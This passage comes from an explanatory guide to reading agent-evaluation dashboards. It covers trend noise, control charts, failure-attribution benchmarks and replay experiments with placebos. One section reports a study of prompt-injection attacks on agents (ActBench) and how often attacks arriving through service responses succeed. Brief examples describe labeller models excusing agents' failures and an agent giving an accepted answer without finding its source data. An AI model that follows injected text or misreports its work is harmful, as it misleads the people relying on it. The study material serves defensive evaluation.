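The decline isn't well established either. With week 1's mix of tasks, its interval runs from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 1.9, and it is this wide mostly because week 2 had only 50 hard tasks. There is no sign of improvement, and there was perhaps a slight decline.

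Both remedies require task types that don't depend on the result. If staff label a request "hard" after the agent has struggled with it, a worse agent will get more "hard" labels and appear to have had a harder week. The shop should sort requests by something known at the start, such as whether the customer disputes an earlier decision. The mix of requests can also shift within a category, so a fixed test set repeated every week is a useful second check.

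### Release markers

Many trend charts show a vertical line on the day a new version went live. If the success rate jumps just after the line, most people will credit the release, but several other changes could produce the same jump:

| Change in the same week | How it could raise the line | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider updates the model behind the same name | Compare the model versions in the traces, if the provider supplies them |
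| Prompt | Someone rewrites the refund instructions separately from the release | Look at the prompt's edit history |
| Grader | A new grader passes more runs | Run the old and new graders on the same stored traces |
| Traffic | Fewer customers dispute a decision | Compare rates within each type of task |

Even if nothing else changes, the timing of a fix can make it look more effective than it is. Teams often release a fix after an unusually bad week. If the week was bad partly by chance, the next one will probably be better whether or not the fix works.

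Grader changes do coincide with model releases. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports in a footnote that the default grader for a long-conversation benchmark often mis-scored answers, and that a different model graded them more accurately. As with Princeton's changed consistency formula, scores from the old and new graders don't belong on the same line. Baselines can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the safety report for a later model, warns that its figures for older models come from those models' latest versions and may differ from the figures published at launch.

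A randomised rollout would show whether the release affected the success rate. The shop assigns each customer at random to the old or new version during the same week. Both groups then have the same traffic, grader and outages, apart from chance differences, so a difference in success rates larger than chance would explain must come from the release. The shop should randomise customers instead of single requests, because one person's requests are related and using both versions could distort the comparison.

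The size of the groups limits how precisely the shop can compare the two versions. With 900 runs a week and a success rate near 96%, the shop can measure the difference to within about 2.6 percentage points if it splits the runs evenly. If only a tenth of customers get the new version, the margin grows to 4.3 points. A small trial exposes fewer customers to a bad release, but it will detect only a large change.

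Some companies instead move one group of customers at a time to the new version. The results are less convincing if the company starts with the customers whose tasks are simplest, since they would have had a high success rate anyway. But if it chooses the order at random, and each group's success rate rises just after that group switches, a change in traffic or grader on one date can't easily explain the pattern.

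Either method tests the whole release. If the release includes a new model and a new prompt, the shop would need to test them separately and together to find out which one helped. The shop can also check the method itself by giving both groups the same version for a week. If the dashboard shows significant differences much more often than it should, its error bars are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model.

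### Axes and smoothing

On a bar chart whose axis starts at 90%, the bar for the first week's 96.0% is about 64% taller than the bar for the second week's 93.7%. On an axis that starts at zero, it is only 2.5% taller. Starting at zero is safer for bar charts because people compare the lengths of the bars. But here it makes the change look trivial, even though failures marked by the grader rose by 58%, from 36 to 57. If the shop is mainly interested in failures, it can chart the failure rate on an axis that starts at zero, which shows the increase in proportion.

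Line and dot charts don't need to start at zero, so the designer has to choose a range. Witt, a psychologist at Colorado State University, proposes basing it on the standard deviation of the data and argues that this makes graphs easier to understand. Witt tested ranges of one to two standard deviations in five experiments, but each had only 9 to 20 participants, which is little evidence for a general rule. On a dashboard, keeping the range constant is probably as important as choosing it well. Many charting tools rescale the axis to fit the latest data, which can make small changes in a quiet month look as large as those in a crisis.

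In a chart with two vertical axes, how the lines appear to relate depends on the range the designer chooses for each axis. If the left axis shows the success rate and the right one shows cost per run, the designer can make the lines cross in the week of a release, run side by side or drift apart without changing the data. Two separate charts, one above the other with the same dates, let readers compare the timing without creating a crossing that could seem meaningful.

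Smoothing hides when changes happened. If an agent's daily success rate falls from 96% to 89% overnight and stays there, an average of the past seven days falls by one point a day for a week, so a sudden fault looks like a gradual decline. If the average is centred, with three days on each side, the line starts to fall three days before the fault, and a release that caused the fault would appear to have come too late to cause it. The dashboard should keep the daily values visible behind any smoothed line.

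### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI's livestream for GPT-5 in August 2025 included two charts whose bars didn't match their numbers. On a chart of coding scores, the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the one for 30.8%, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both (FlowingData, *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction*, 2025). On a chart of how often models deceived users, the bar labelled 50.0% was shorter than the one labelled 47.4%.

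The 50.0% belonged to GPT-5 and the 47.4% to an older model, o3. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI later published a chart with 16.5% for GPT-5, which fits the original bar at about a third of o3's height. The lower figure also fits OpenAI's launch post, which describes GPT-5 as less deceptive than o3 "across the board". The deception chart therefore had a roughly correct bar with a wrong label, which made GPT-5 look worse than it was. The coding chart exaggerated GPT-5's lead over o3 because its bars didn't match its correct labels.

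A viewer couldn't have told from the deception chart alone whether the bar or the label was wrong. But a program could have found both faults before the launch by checking that the ratio of height to label was the same for every bar.

In the corrected coding chart, GPT-5's score of 74.9% covered only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones OpenAI's launch post says it had validated on its own systems. PC Gamer notes that some observers objected to this because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%. GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks would be between 71.5% and 76.1%, depending on how it did on the other 23. The standard error is also about two points, so a lead of 0.4 points doesn't show which model was better.

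### Threshold colours and control charts

Many dashboards colour a number green, amber or red. Suppose the shop uses green for 95% and above, amber for 90% to 95% and red below 90%. With 900 runs a week, an agent whose true pass rate stays at 95.5% would turn amber by chance in about one week in five. An agent whose true pass rate fell from 99% to 95.5% would fail more than four times as often but still be green most weeks. In a category with 20 runs, one failure is green, two are amber and three are red.

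A control chart asks whether this week is unusual for this agent. Factories have used them since the 1920s. The chart has a centre line at the average from a stable period and limits three standard errors either side. For an agent that normally passes 96% of 900 runs, the limits are

96% ± 3 × 0.65 points, or 94.0% to 98.0%

The second week's 93.7% is below the lower limit, so someone should investigate. The agent that fell from 99% to 95.5% would also trigger an alert, because its lower limit would be 98.0%. If nothing changes, limits this wide should produce a false alarm about once in 370 weeks.

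However, a control chart can't show whether the agent is good enough. An agent that steadily fails 15% of refunds is statistically "in control". The shop needs a separate target based on what its customers can tolerate, which it can draw as a labelled line on the same chart. The shop needs to improve the agent if it misses the target, and to find out what changed if a point falls outside the control limits.

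Control charts work poorly with few runs. At 50 runs a week, the lower limit falls to 87.7% and the upper limit is above 100%, so no single week can count as an improvement. If the agent's true pass rate dropped to 90%, the chart would give an alert in only about a quarter of weeks. For rare failures, the shop could chart the number of runs between failures, or combine several weeks, though warnings would then come later.

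These limits also assume that runs are independent. One outdated policy can cause dozens of failures in the same week, so weekly rates may vary much more than the formula expects. If they vary 1.9 times as much, false alarms come about one week in nine, and staff will soon ignore the chart. Basing the limits on how much past weeks differed from one another works better, but it takes a few months of data with no major changes.

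The centre line should stay fixed until someone decides to reset it and records why. If software recalculates it from recent weeks, a slow decline will lower the limits too and may never trigger an alert. A change in the mix of tasks can also push a point outside the limits, so the shop should keep a separate chart for each type of task that has enough runs.

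## Showing the cause of a failure: category charts, timelines and highlighted steps

The shop's control chart can show that a week was unusual, but not why. To find the cause, most people will look at a bar chart of failure categories or the timeline with step 4 in red. Both are made by reading finished traces, so they can show what happened, and often in what order, but not what would have happened if a step had gone differently.

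### Why the most common category may not be a cause

To make a category chart, a person or a language model reads each failed run and picks a label for what went wrong, and the dashboard counts the labels. A feature can be common among failures only because it is common in successful runs too, so the tallest bar may not be the most important thing to fix.

Suppose the shop's staff have reviewed all 900 finished runs, found the 69 bad ones and noted two features of every run. (These counts are invented, and a run can have both features.)

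| Feature | Share of failures | Share of successes | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't recheck the amount before paying | 46 of 69 (67%) | 554 of 831 (67%) | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| The agent applied an outdated policy | 40 of 69 (58%) | 12 of 831 (1.4%) | 77% | 3.4% |

In a chart of failures alone, the missing recheck would have the longest bar. But the agent skipped the recheck just as often when it got the refund right. The outdated policy would have a shorter bar, even though most runs that used it failed. In the 12 that succeeded, the old and new policies happened to give the same refund.

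MAST, the list of 14 failure types that Cemri and colleagues drew up from 150 traces, has the same problem. It includes failures to verify work, which its creators report "appear frequently even in successful runs", as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) note in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Cemri and colleagues tested some design changes, which brought improvements of 9.4% and 15.6%, but these improvements don't confirm that the labels on individual failures are correct.

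The remedy is to show each category's rate among successful runs beside its rate among failed ones. This requires labelling a sample of successful runs too, ideally by someone who doesn't know the results, since a labeller who knows that a run failed will probably look harder for faults.

The extra column can rule out a bad explanation, but it can't prove that an explanation is correct. For example, the agent's search tool might return the outdated policy mostly for disputed requests, which fail more often anyway. The equal rates for the recheck could also mislead. If the agent rechecks the amount mainly in difficult cases, the recheck might prevent errors there and still show no overall benefit. Comparing rates within each type of request, as for a mix shift, would help with both problems.

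### When the test set produces the pattern

A category can also be common because the test's designers included many cases of it. Researchers use ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs on 300 pairs of tasks, to study attacks that try to make agents act unsafely. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could label how the successful attacks reached the agent for 266 of the task pairs. In 225 of these, the attack arrived in a response from a service, and in the other 41 it came from local files or similar sources.

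Service responses carried 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the labelled task pairs (225 of 266). They would therefore dominate a bar chart of successful attacks even if the route made no difference. A reader who saw only that chart could take it as strong evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to what services send them.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp then adjusted for the type of unsafe behaviour and the method of attack, and got an odds ratio of 1.15. This is the odds of success for an attack through a service divided by the odds for the other route, so a value of 1 means no difference. The interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so using a service might reduce the odds of success by more than a third or double them. The data are too weak to show an effect in either direction or to rule one out.

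The records were also uneven. The researchers could recover the agent's first exposure to the attack in 96.65% of the service cases but only 69.31% of the others, just below the 70% minimum they had set before looking at the outcomes. Rates calculated from the recovered cases could therefore differ between routes simply because one route leaves better records.

The shop could make the same mistake with a chart titled "failures by system involved". The payment service would have the tallest bar because nearly every refund uses it. Each bar should be labelled with the number of tasks that could have produced that kind of failure.

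### Mistakes in the labels

Language models are still poor at naming the type of error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested them on 300 failed runs in which other researchers had planted the errors, so the correct labels were known. Its own method was correct at most 41% of the time, and three simpler methods were correct between 24% and 28% of the time. With labels this unreliable, the order of the bars in a category chart may reflect the labelling model's biases more than the agent's failures.

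*Verifying the Verifiers* reports that weaker models used as labellers tended to blame faulty tasks for the agent's own failures and to give plausible defences of the agent's actions. A team relying on such a model would see a tall "bad task" bar and might rewrite its tests when it should be fixing its agent. The best automatic labeller, which could run code and tests in a sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between human annotators. These results come from one software benchmark, where a labeller can check much of its reasoning by running code or tests.

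A category chart can also count one mistake in several bars. Jarmak gives the example of a planning error that leads to four visible defects, which a chart of defects would count separately.

Category charts can also mislead when the sample is small. Yuan and colleagues sorted 16 imperfect spreadsheet runs into seven categories, and the largest two had four runs each. A chart would show each of those two at 25%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 50%. Yuan and colleagues warn that the categories are specific to that sample and to the one person who labelled it.

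### What the marks on a timeline mean

A trace viewer builds a timeline from logged events. Yuan and colleagues' ClawTrace records eight kinds of event: the start and end of each session, model call, tool call and helper agent. The viewer matches each start to its end, identifies which step launched which, and draws a bar for each step.

Other viewers use a similar layout to show different things. Kawamoto, Higo and Kula (2026), in *Agent ATO*, describe one for coding agents:

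| Visual feature | Agent ATO | ClawTrace |
|---|---|---|
| One mark | A model response and all the tool calls it triggers | One model call, tool call or helper agent |
| Position from left to right | Order only | Time |
| Length of the mark | No meaning | Duration |
| Nesting | None | Shows which step launched a helper agent |

Suppose the refund agent reads the policy in one second and the payment service takes 20 seconds to respond. In a viewer like ClawTrace, the payment bar is 20 times longer, which helps readers find delays but doesn't show which step went wrong. In Agent ATO, the two marks are the same size, so the delay isn't visible.

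The meanings of colours also differ between tools. In Agent ATO, red marks an action that changes files, such as an ordinary edit, while the shop's dashboard uses red for an error. An engineer who uses both could easily mistake normal work for a fault, so the legend needs to be on the screen and not in the manual.

A reader who understands every mark on a timeline can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Kawamoto and colleagues ran the same coding agent ten times on each of two bug reports. Their timeline shows that in one run the agent repeatedly edited the code and then tested it, while in another it made similar edits without testing them. They didn't assess whether either run fixed the bug, so a reader can't conclude that the second run failed because the agent didn't test its work. The researchers present the timeline as a way to find parts of the log that deserve a closer look,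 which is a reasonable use for it.

### Why step 4 is red

Here is the failed refund that the manager opened, again invented:

| Step | What happened | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent confirmed the customer's identity | Green |
| 2 | It found her order for a $40 lamp | Green |
| 3 | It read last year's refund policy and decided that she was due $14 | Green |
| 4 | It asked the payment service for a $14 refund, and the service paid it | Red |
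| 5 | It told her that the refund was on its way | Green |

Step 4 is red because the ledger check found the wrong amount there. But the agent had already chosen that amount at step 3, and the payment service did what the agent asked. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* warns that in longer runs, the mistake and its symptom can be many steps apart.

The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. In this run it is probably step 3, though only a replay with that step changed could test this. Paying $40 at step 4 would also have saved the run, so showing that a correction at step 4 works doesn't show that the trouble began there. Someone had also left last year's policy where the agent could find it. That cause lies outside the run, so the timeline doesn't show it, and correcting step 3 in this run wouldn't protect the next customer.

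Deng and colleagues describe a similar chain in a real trace, where a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. Another compared the rankings at step 16, but left *Demon Slayer* out of the top ten and included the film below it. At step 19 the team answered five, when the right answer was six. A viewer that highlighted the wrong answer would mark step 19, and one that highlighted the source of the data would mark step 12, so both would miss the error at step 16.

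### Parallel steps, missing events and stated reasons

Agents sometimes make several tool calls at once. If the refund agent looks up the order and the policy at the same time, a timeline that shows only order has to put one before the other. Readers may then assume that the earlier lookup influenced the later one. Overlapping bars on a time axis make this mistake less likely, but if two machines record the times, a small difference between their clocks can reverse the displayed order of two quick steps.

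Nesting has a similar limit. It shows that one step launched another, but not that the agent used the result. Yuan and colleagues estimate whether it did by measuring how much of a helper agent's output reappears in the final message. They couldn't test the estimate because none of the 50 runs available to them launched a helper.

A timeline also doesn't show what the logging code didn't record. If an employee edited the policy page between steps 2 and 3, the viewer would show nothing there, or at most a gap that looks like a slow response. With a list of the systems that the trace doesn't cover, such as the policy page's edit history, an engineer would at least know where else to look.

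Many trace viewers also show the agent's own explanation next to a step, such as "I refunded $14 because the customer accepted a partial refund." A model generated that explanation, so even though it sounds like a cause, it could be wrong for the same reasons as the agent's report that it succeeded.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models' written answers can leave out information present in their internal activity. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave small language models traces of failed runs and asked which step was at fault. They also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to find the faulty step from the models' internal activity. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the written answers were right at most 14% of the time on the shorter traces, while the best probe was right 48%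 of the time. Because the probes learned from labelled examples, and the models were judging other agents' runs, not explaining their own actions, the result doesn't show how often agents' stated reasons are wrong. It is still a good argument for labelling those statements "agent's explanation" instead of "reason".

### How readers infer causes from charts

The experiments below tested ordinary charts, not agent timelines, so they can't show how often an engineer would mistake a step highlighted in red for the cause of a failure.

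In the three experiments by Xiong and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a causal statement from 0 to 100:

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers varied | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | Format, with named topics | Two-bar chart 77, text 71, line chart 68, scatter plot 67 |
| 2 | 129 | Number of groups, without topics | Two groups 85, eight groups 83, 16 groups 64 |
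| 3 | 62 (target) | Type of mark, without grouping | Dots 55, lines 52, bars 43 |

Bars got the highest ratings in the first experiment and the lowest in the third, so the bars themselves probably weren't the problem. The second experiment suggests that grouping the data was the main influence. But agreement that the variables were merely correlated also fell there, from 92 with two groups to 70 with 16. Participants may have seen a weaker relationship overall in the more detailed charts, without becoming more careful about causes.

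The question format also matters, as the results were much less dramatic than the agreement ratings when participants in the first experiment wrote their own conclusions before seeing any statement. They drew causal conclusions from 34% of the bar charts and 18% of the line charts. Everyone who drew a causal conclusion treated the variable on the horizontal axis as the cause. A timeline has time on that axis, which might encourage people to see earlier steps as causes of later ones. Xiong and colleagues leave dashboards to future work and consider it too early for firm design guidelines.

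Readers' existing beliefs also affect whether they see a cause in a chart. In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024) first asked people to rate 56 possible causal links from 1 to 5 without seeing any data. Of the 92 participants whose answers were analysed, 86 gave the lowest rating to the idea that ice cream sales cause shark attacks. Another 229 participants rated the same links while looking at charts of artificial data. They gave higher ratings to links that the first group had found plausible. Ratings also rose with the strength of the plotted relationship, by about 1.3 points from weakest to strongest for implausible links and 1.0 points for plausible ones, so the charted data mattered somewhat less for plausible links. Similarly, an engineer who already distrusts the payment service may readily believe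 that the red payment step caused the failure.

One possible remedy is a better comparison group. When a user filters data, most charts compare the selected cases with all the others. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* describes CoFact, a prototype that adds a group of unselected cases that closely resemble the selected ones. A user who filters house sales by floor area, for example, can compare the selected houses with others that differ in area but are otherwise similar. An experiment with simple bar charts and line graphs gave tentative evidence that such comparisons partly reduce mistaken causal conclusions.

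The shop could compare each of the 52 runs that used the outdated policy with a run that used the current policy for a similar product, price and type of request. This would be fairer than comparing them with all 848 other runs, but it still wouldn't account for unrecorded differences.

Trace viewers need user studies of their own. Kawamoto and colleagues plan to compare Agent ATO with reading raw logs, but so far their evidence is their own interpretation of selected runs from two tasks.

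### How well software finds the decisive step

A dashboard can highlight the step that a language model picks as decisive, rather than the step where the error message appears. Researchers test this method on failed runs in which someone has already labelled the decisive step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known dataset, Who&When, which contains failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. *AgenTracer*, presented at a 2026 conference, reported that the accuracy of leading reasoning models was still generally below 10%, and introduced a small model trained for the task.

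Results had improved a lot by autumn 2026. The next table combines figures from Zheng and colleagues with figures from *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Zheng and colleagues asked general-purpose models directly, while *ReCast* describes a trained method that uses a model's internal activity. Who&When has one part with short runs, averaging about 9 steps, and another with longer runs, averaging about 29.

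| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16% | 6% |
| AgenTracer's trained model | 37% | 21% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52% | 36% |

The order of the last three rows means little. The percentages for Opus and GPT-5.6 are consistent with tests on only 63 short and 28 long runs, so the result of one long run would change a score by 3.6 points. Jin and colleagues used 124 short and 58 long runs.

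Deng and colleagues report the highest score on the two parts combined, with 52.7% for the step and 72.3% for the agent. Their method, DeFA, maps which steps used information from which others, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards through the map. It came within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of runs. This was barely better than a simple prompt to the same model, which came within three steps in 68.5% of runs but found the exact step in only 17.9%. Coming within three steps is easy in a short run. In a nine-step run, a guess in the middle is within three steps of seven of the nine.

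If the refund dashboard used the best method, which has an accuracy of about 53%, it would often highlight the wrong step. Of the 36 runs the grader flagged, about 8 are good runs with no decisive step. Of the 28 real failures, about 13 would have the wrong step in red, so around 21 of the 36 highlights would be misleading. The real figure could be higher or lower, because refund runs are shorter than most in Who&When and involve only one agent.

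Some of the "wrong" answers on these tests may be reasonable. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that labelling a step as decisive is a judgment, and that the tests count an equally valid repair at another step as an error. Two experts could easily disagree about whether step 3 or step 4 of the refund was decisive.

High scores can also be misleading. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always choosing the last step as the decisive one is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. On failures whose decisive step the researchers could confirm by replay, the same rule did little better than chance. If a vendor advertises 80% accuracy, a buyer should ask how well this rule does on the same runs.

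### Planted errors and natural ones

*Who&When Pro* avoids most of the uncertainty about labels by creating failures deliberately. It repeats a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, introduces an error there and lets the run continue. This method produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. Because the original run succeeded and the location of the error is known, nobody has to work out the decisive step afterwards.

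Planted errors seem to be much easier to find:

| Method | Right step on Who&When | Right step on Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole trace (Deng and colleagues) | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| ReCast | 45.4% short runs, 33.3% long runs | 91.4% |

ReCast had trained on other runs from Who&When Pro before that test, which probably helped. The runs also have fewer steps to choose from, and Jin and colleagues found that a random choice is right 26% of the time. Mistaken labels in Who&When could also lower the scores there. But these differences may not explain the whole gap. A planted error may stand out because it interrupts a run that was going well, whereas a natural failure can develop from several doubtful decisions, none of which looks wrong alone.

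The scores show that a tool can score high on planted errors and much lower on natural failures, though they don't directly measure how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. Even on Who&When Pro alone, the one-prompt approach scored 26% in Jin and colleagues' test and 68% in Deng and colleagues' test. The two tests used different DeepSeek models and different selections of runs. A published accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how a tool will perform on refunds. The shop should test the tool on natural failures of its own agent that people have carefully reviewed.

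### Labels, candidates and arrows

The wording on a dashboard should match what its builders know:

| Misleading label | Better label |
|---|---|
| Root cause: step 4 | First visible error: step 4 |
| Reason for the refund | Agent's explanation |
| Top cause of failure: no recheck | No recheck: 67% of failures, 67% of successes |

If software suggests a decisive step, the viewer should show several candidates and the method's measured accuracy. On one set of runs, ReCast's first choice was right in 36% of runs, and its top five included the right step in 78%. A long list isn't much help, though, because it can include the right step by chance. A single random choice was right in about 13% of those runs, so five random choices might have included the right step in up to 63%. In a five-step refund run, five candidates would include every step.

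For the refund, two possible steps are enough. With invented counts, the panel could read: "Possible decisive steps: 3, then 4. The first suggestion was right in 26 of 50 reviewed failures." The 95% interval for that accuracy is about 39% to 65%, so 50 reviews are enough to show that the first suggestion is often wrong, but too few to choose between two similarly accurate tools.

An arrow between two steps suggests that one caused the other, so a dashboard should draw one only where the log records that a step used another step's output. Deng and colleagues distinguish links that follow from how the system works, such as a tool request and its result, from links that a language model infers by reading the trace. Inferred links help DeFA find errors, but if a dashboard draws both kinds the same way, readers can't tell which ones are guesses. The shop could list the inferred links as text,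 labelled as guesses.

Recorded links also need to be selective. An agent's model usually receives the whole conversation so far each time it chooses an action, so every earlier step is technically an input to every later decision, and a diagram of all those links would be unreadable. Tracking specific values is more useful. For example, the logging code can record that the $14 in the payment request came from step 3. An arrow based on that record shows where information went, but the mistake may be somewhere else. In the film example, the comparison at step 16 did use the table from step 12, but the table was correct.

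## Showing and testing branches

Next to the timeline of the failed refund, the dashboard shows a second path that leaves the run at step 4 and ends in success. Engineers produced it by restoring the run to that step in a copy of the shop's systems, changing the refund from $14 to $40 and letting the agent continue. This is better evidence about the cause than a red mark, because they actually ran the second path. But they ran it only once, and the agent might have recovered without the change.

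### What a branch can stand for

Trace viewers draw very different things as branches:

| What the branch shows | Did it run? | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| An alternative the agent considered | No | Before paying, the agent writes that it could pass the request to staff |
| A repeated attempt at the task | Yes, on the real task | The first attempt crashes and the second pays $40 |
| A replay with a change | Yes, but afterwards and usually in a copy | Engineers return to step 4 and change $14 to $40 |

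*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) mentions Hippo, a tool that displays a model's reasoning as an interactive tree. Such a tree can help people follow long reasoning, but an option the agent only considered has no outcome. Nobody knows what the shop's staff would have done with the lamp request, so a viewing tool shouldn't draw that option as a path with an end state.

Repeated attempts do have outcomes, but they often depend on one another. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the records of teams of agents wherever the agents made a new plan. One session contained four attempts, including one that looked for a web page by scrolling and one that used a calendar. Each attempt began with the changes left by earlier ones, which a diagram of parallel branches from a single point hides. For the refund agent, such a diagram could hide a double payment.

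Froger and colleagues built an interface that lets developers jump back to an earlier event, edit the agent's thought or tool call, and continue from there. A successful replay shouldn't count towards the agent's success rate, because it is an experiment that engineers ran later and no customer received its result.

### How hidden branches mislead

A viewer that keeps only the best of several attempts shows something close to pass@k, even if the customer got the result of the first attempt. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restarted 536 failed runs from the beginning, without guidance, up to three times each or until one succeeded. Only 37 (6.9%) succeeded. A gallery of those 37 would show only failures that turned into successes, and would leave out the other 499 runs and their 1,497 failed restarts.

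Successes were also unstable. The researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each, with the sampling temperature at zero, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. One successful restart hadn't fixed the original problem. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The agents never found the weather records, but the restart gave the accepted answer, 30%, based on general historical patterns.

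Keeping only the successful replays can also make a harmless step look like a cause. Suppose an engineer runs one edited replay from each of the five steps of a failed refund. None of the edits makes any difference, but the agent recovers by itself 55% of the time. The chance that at least one replay succeeds is

1 − 0.45⁵ ≈ 98%

If the engineer saves only a successful replay, the dashboard will almost always show a "cause".

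### Twenty replays and a placebo

A placebo replay keeps the original action, so it measures how often the agent recovers without the edit. Suppose the engineers run 20 new replays of each type from step 4 of the lamp refund (these results are invented):

| Replay from step 4 | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Edited: pay $40 | 14 | 6 |
| Placebo: pay $14, as in the original run | 11 | 9 |

In the 11 successful placebo replays, the agent noticed before replying that $14 was too little and paid the other $26. In the six failed edited replays, it compared the $40 with last year's policy, which was still in its context, and took back $26.

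The success rates are 70% and 55%, a difference of 15 points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 20) ≈ 0.151

The 95% interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 15.1 points, or about −15 to +45, so the edit might help a lot, do nothing or make things worse. The engineers' original single success is still weaker evidence, since one replay would succeed about 55% of the time even if the edit did nothing.

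With 200 replays of each type and the same success rates, the standard error falls to 4.8 points and the interval is about 6 to 24 points, so the edit probably helps. The engineers would need about 160 replays of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

Even 400 replays would only show whether this edit helps in this run. To learn whether it helps with failed refunds in general, the shop would have to replay many different ones.

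### ReplayRCA

In October 2026, Canale and Soulis released a benchmark that works this way. ReplayRCA tests how well language models can diagnose failed runs in a simulated online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock. The procedure is:

1. An agent attempts a task, and a program compares the final state with the refunds, cancellations, stock changes and emails that the task required.
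2. If the run failed, another model reads all of it and names one step and one replacement action.
3. The software restores the state before that step by carrying out every recorded action again from the start. It stops unless every result matches the recording byte for byte.
4. The software carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues alone. This happens five times.
5. The software does the same five times with the agent's original action, as a placebo.
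6. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

The diagnosing model can't pass advice to the agent, because the software discards any free-text reason the model gives for an action. To exclude failures that looked like bad luck, the researchers kept a run only if the agent had failed at least two of three attempts at the task and at most one of five placebo replays from the run's first irreversible action succeeded.

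This left 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps. The table shows three of the 13 models tested and a baseline that made no edit. Each placebo rate is the difference between the other two columns.

| Diagnosing model | Success after the edit | Success with the placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | 4.5% | 51.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 2.6% | 42.9 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48.7% | 11.6% | 37.1 points |
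| Baseline: random step, no edit | 27.7% | 28.3% | −0.6 points |

GPT-6 Luna ranks below Claude Opus 5.5 with the placebo and would rank above it without the placebo. Neither order is well established, because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The baseline shows how often a replay succeeds when nobody has fixed anything. Placebo replays of the same 62 runs from the first irreversible action succeeded only 3.5% of the time, partly because the researchers had selected runs with a low placebo rate at that step. An engineer therefore can't measure the placebo rate at one step and reuse it at another.

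One 44-step run failed because the agent didn't send the customer a complete email. The models suggested different repairs:

| Edit | Success after the edit | Success with the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: change the amount of a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

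A diagram showing only the edited replays would make the change at step 42 look like a repair that didn't work. Comparison with the placebo replays suggests that the change did harm, although five replays of each type are too few to be sure.

Diagnoses of single runs were also hard to reproduce. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose all 62 runs again, it chose the same step in 74% of them. Its score for a run changed by 21 points on average, while its overall score changed by only 3.5 points. A dashboard that shows one diagnosis of one run therefore relies on a less stable result than the overall score.

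The benchmark covers one simulated shop, and 41 of its 62 failures come from one small model. It also measures whether a repair works, not whether the origin of the failure was found.

### Testing suspected causes with DoVer

DoVer starts with a suspected cause and tests it. For each attempt in a failed session, a language model names a faulty step and rewrites an instruction or plan. The software then restores the session to that step and runs it three times with the new text. Ma and colleagues call the suspicion validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. They call it refuted if most of the runs followed the new instruction but made little or no progress. These are the results for three sets of tasks:

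| Tasks | Suspicions tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

Overall, the tests validated only 21% of the 234 suspicions. If a dashboard had marked all of them as causes, the tests would not have supported most of those labels.

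More than half of the tests were inconclusive, usually because the agent didn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, the software told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could scroll only one page at a time. The run failed again, but because the agent hadn't followed the instruction, the failure was not evidence for or against the suspected cause. After the researchers added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved the handling of PDFs, three previously inconclusive cases succeeded. A dashboard should therefore show "edit not followed" separately from "edit didn't help".

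When a test refutes a suspicion, it can also show that the diagnosis was wrong. On a question about train passengers, the model's diagnosis was that an agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. Telling the agent to open the file again didn't help.

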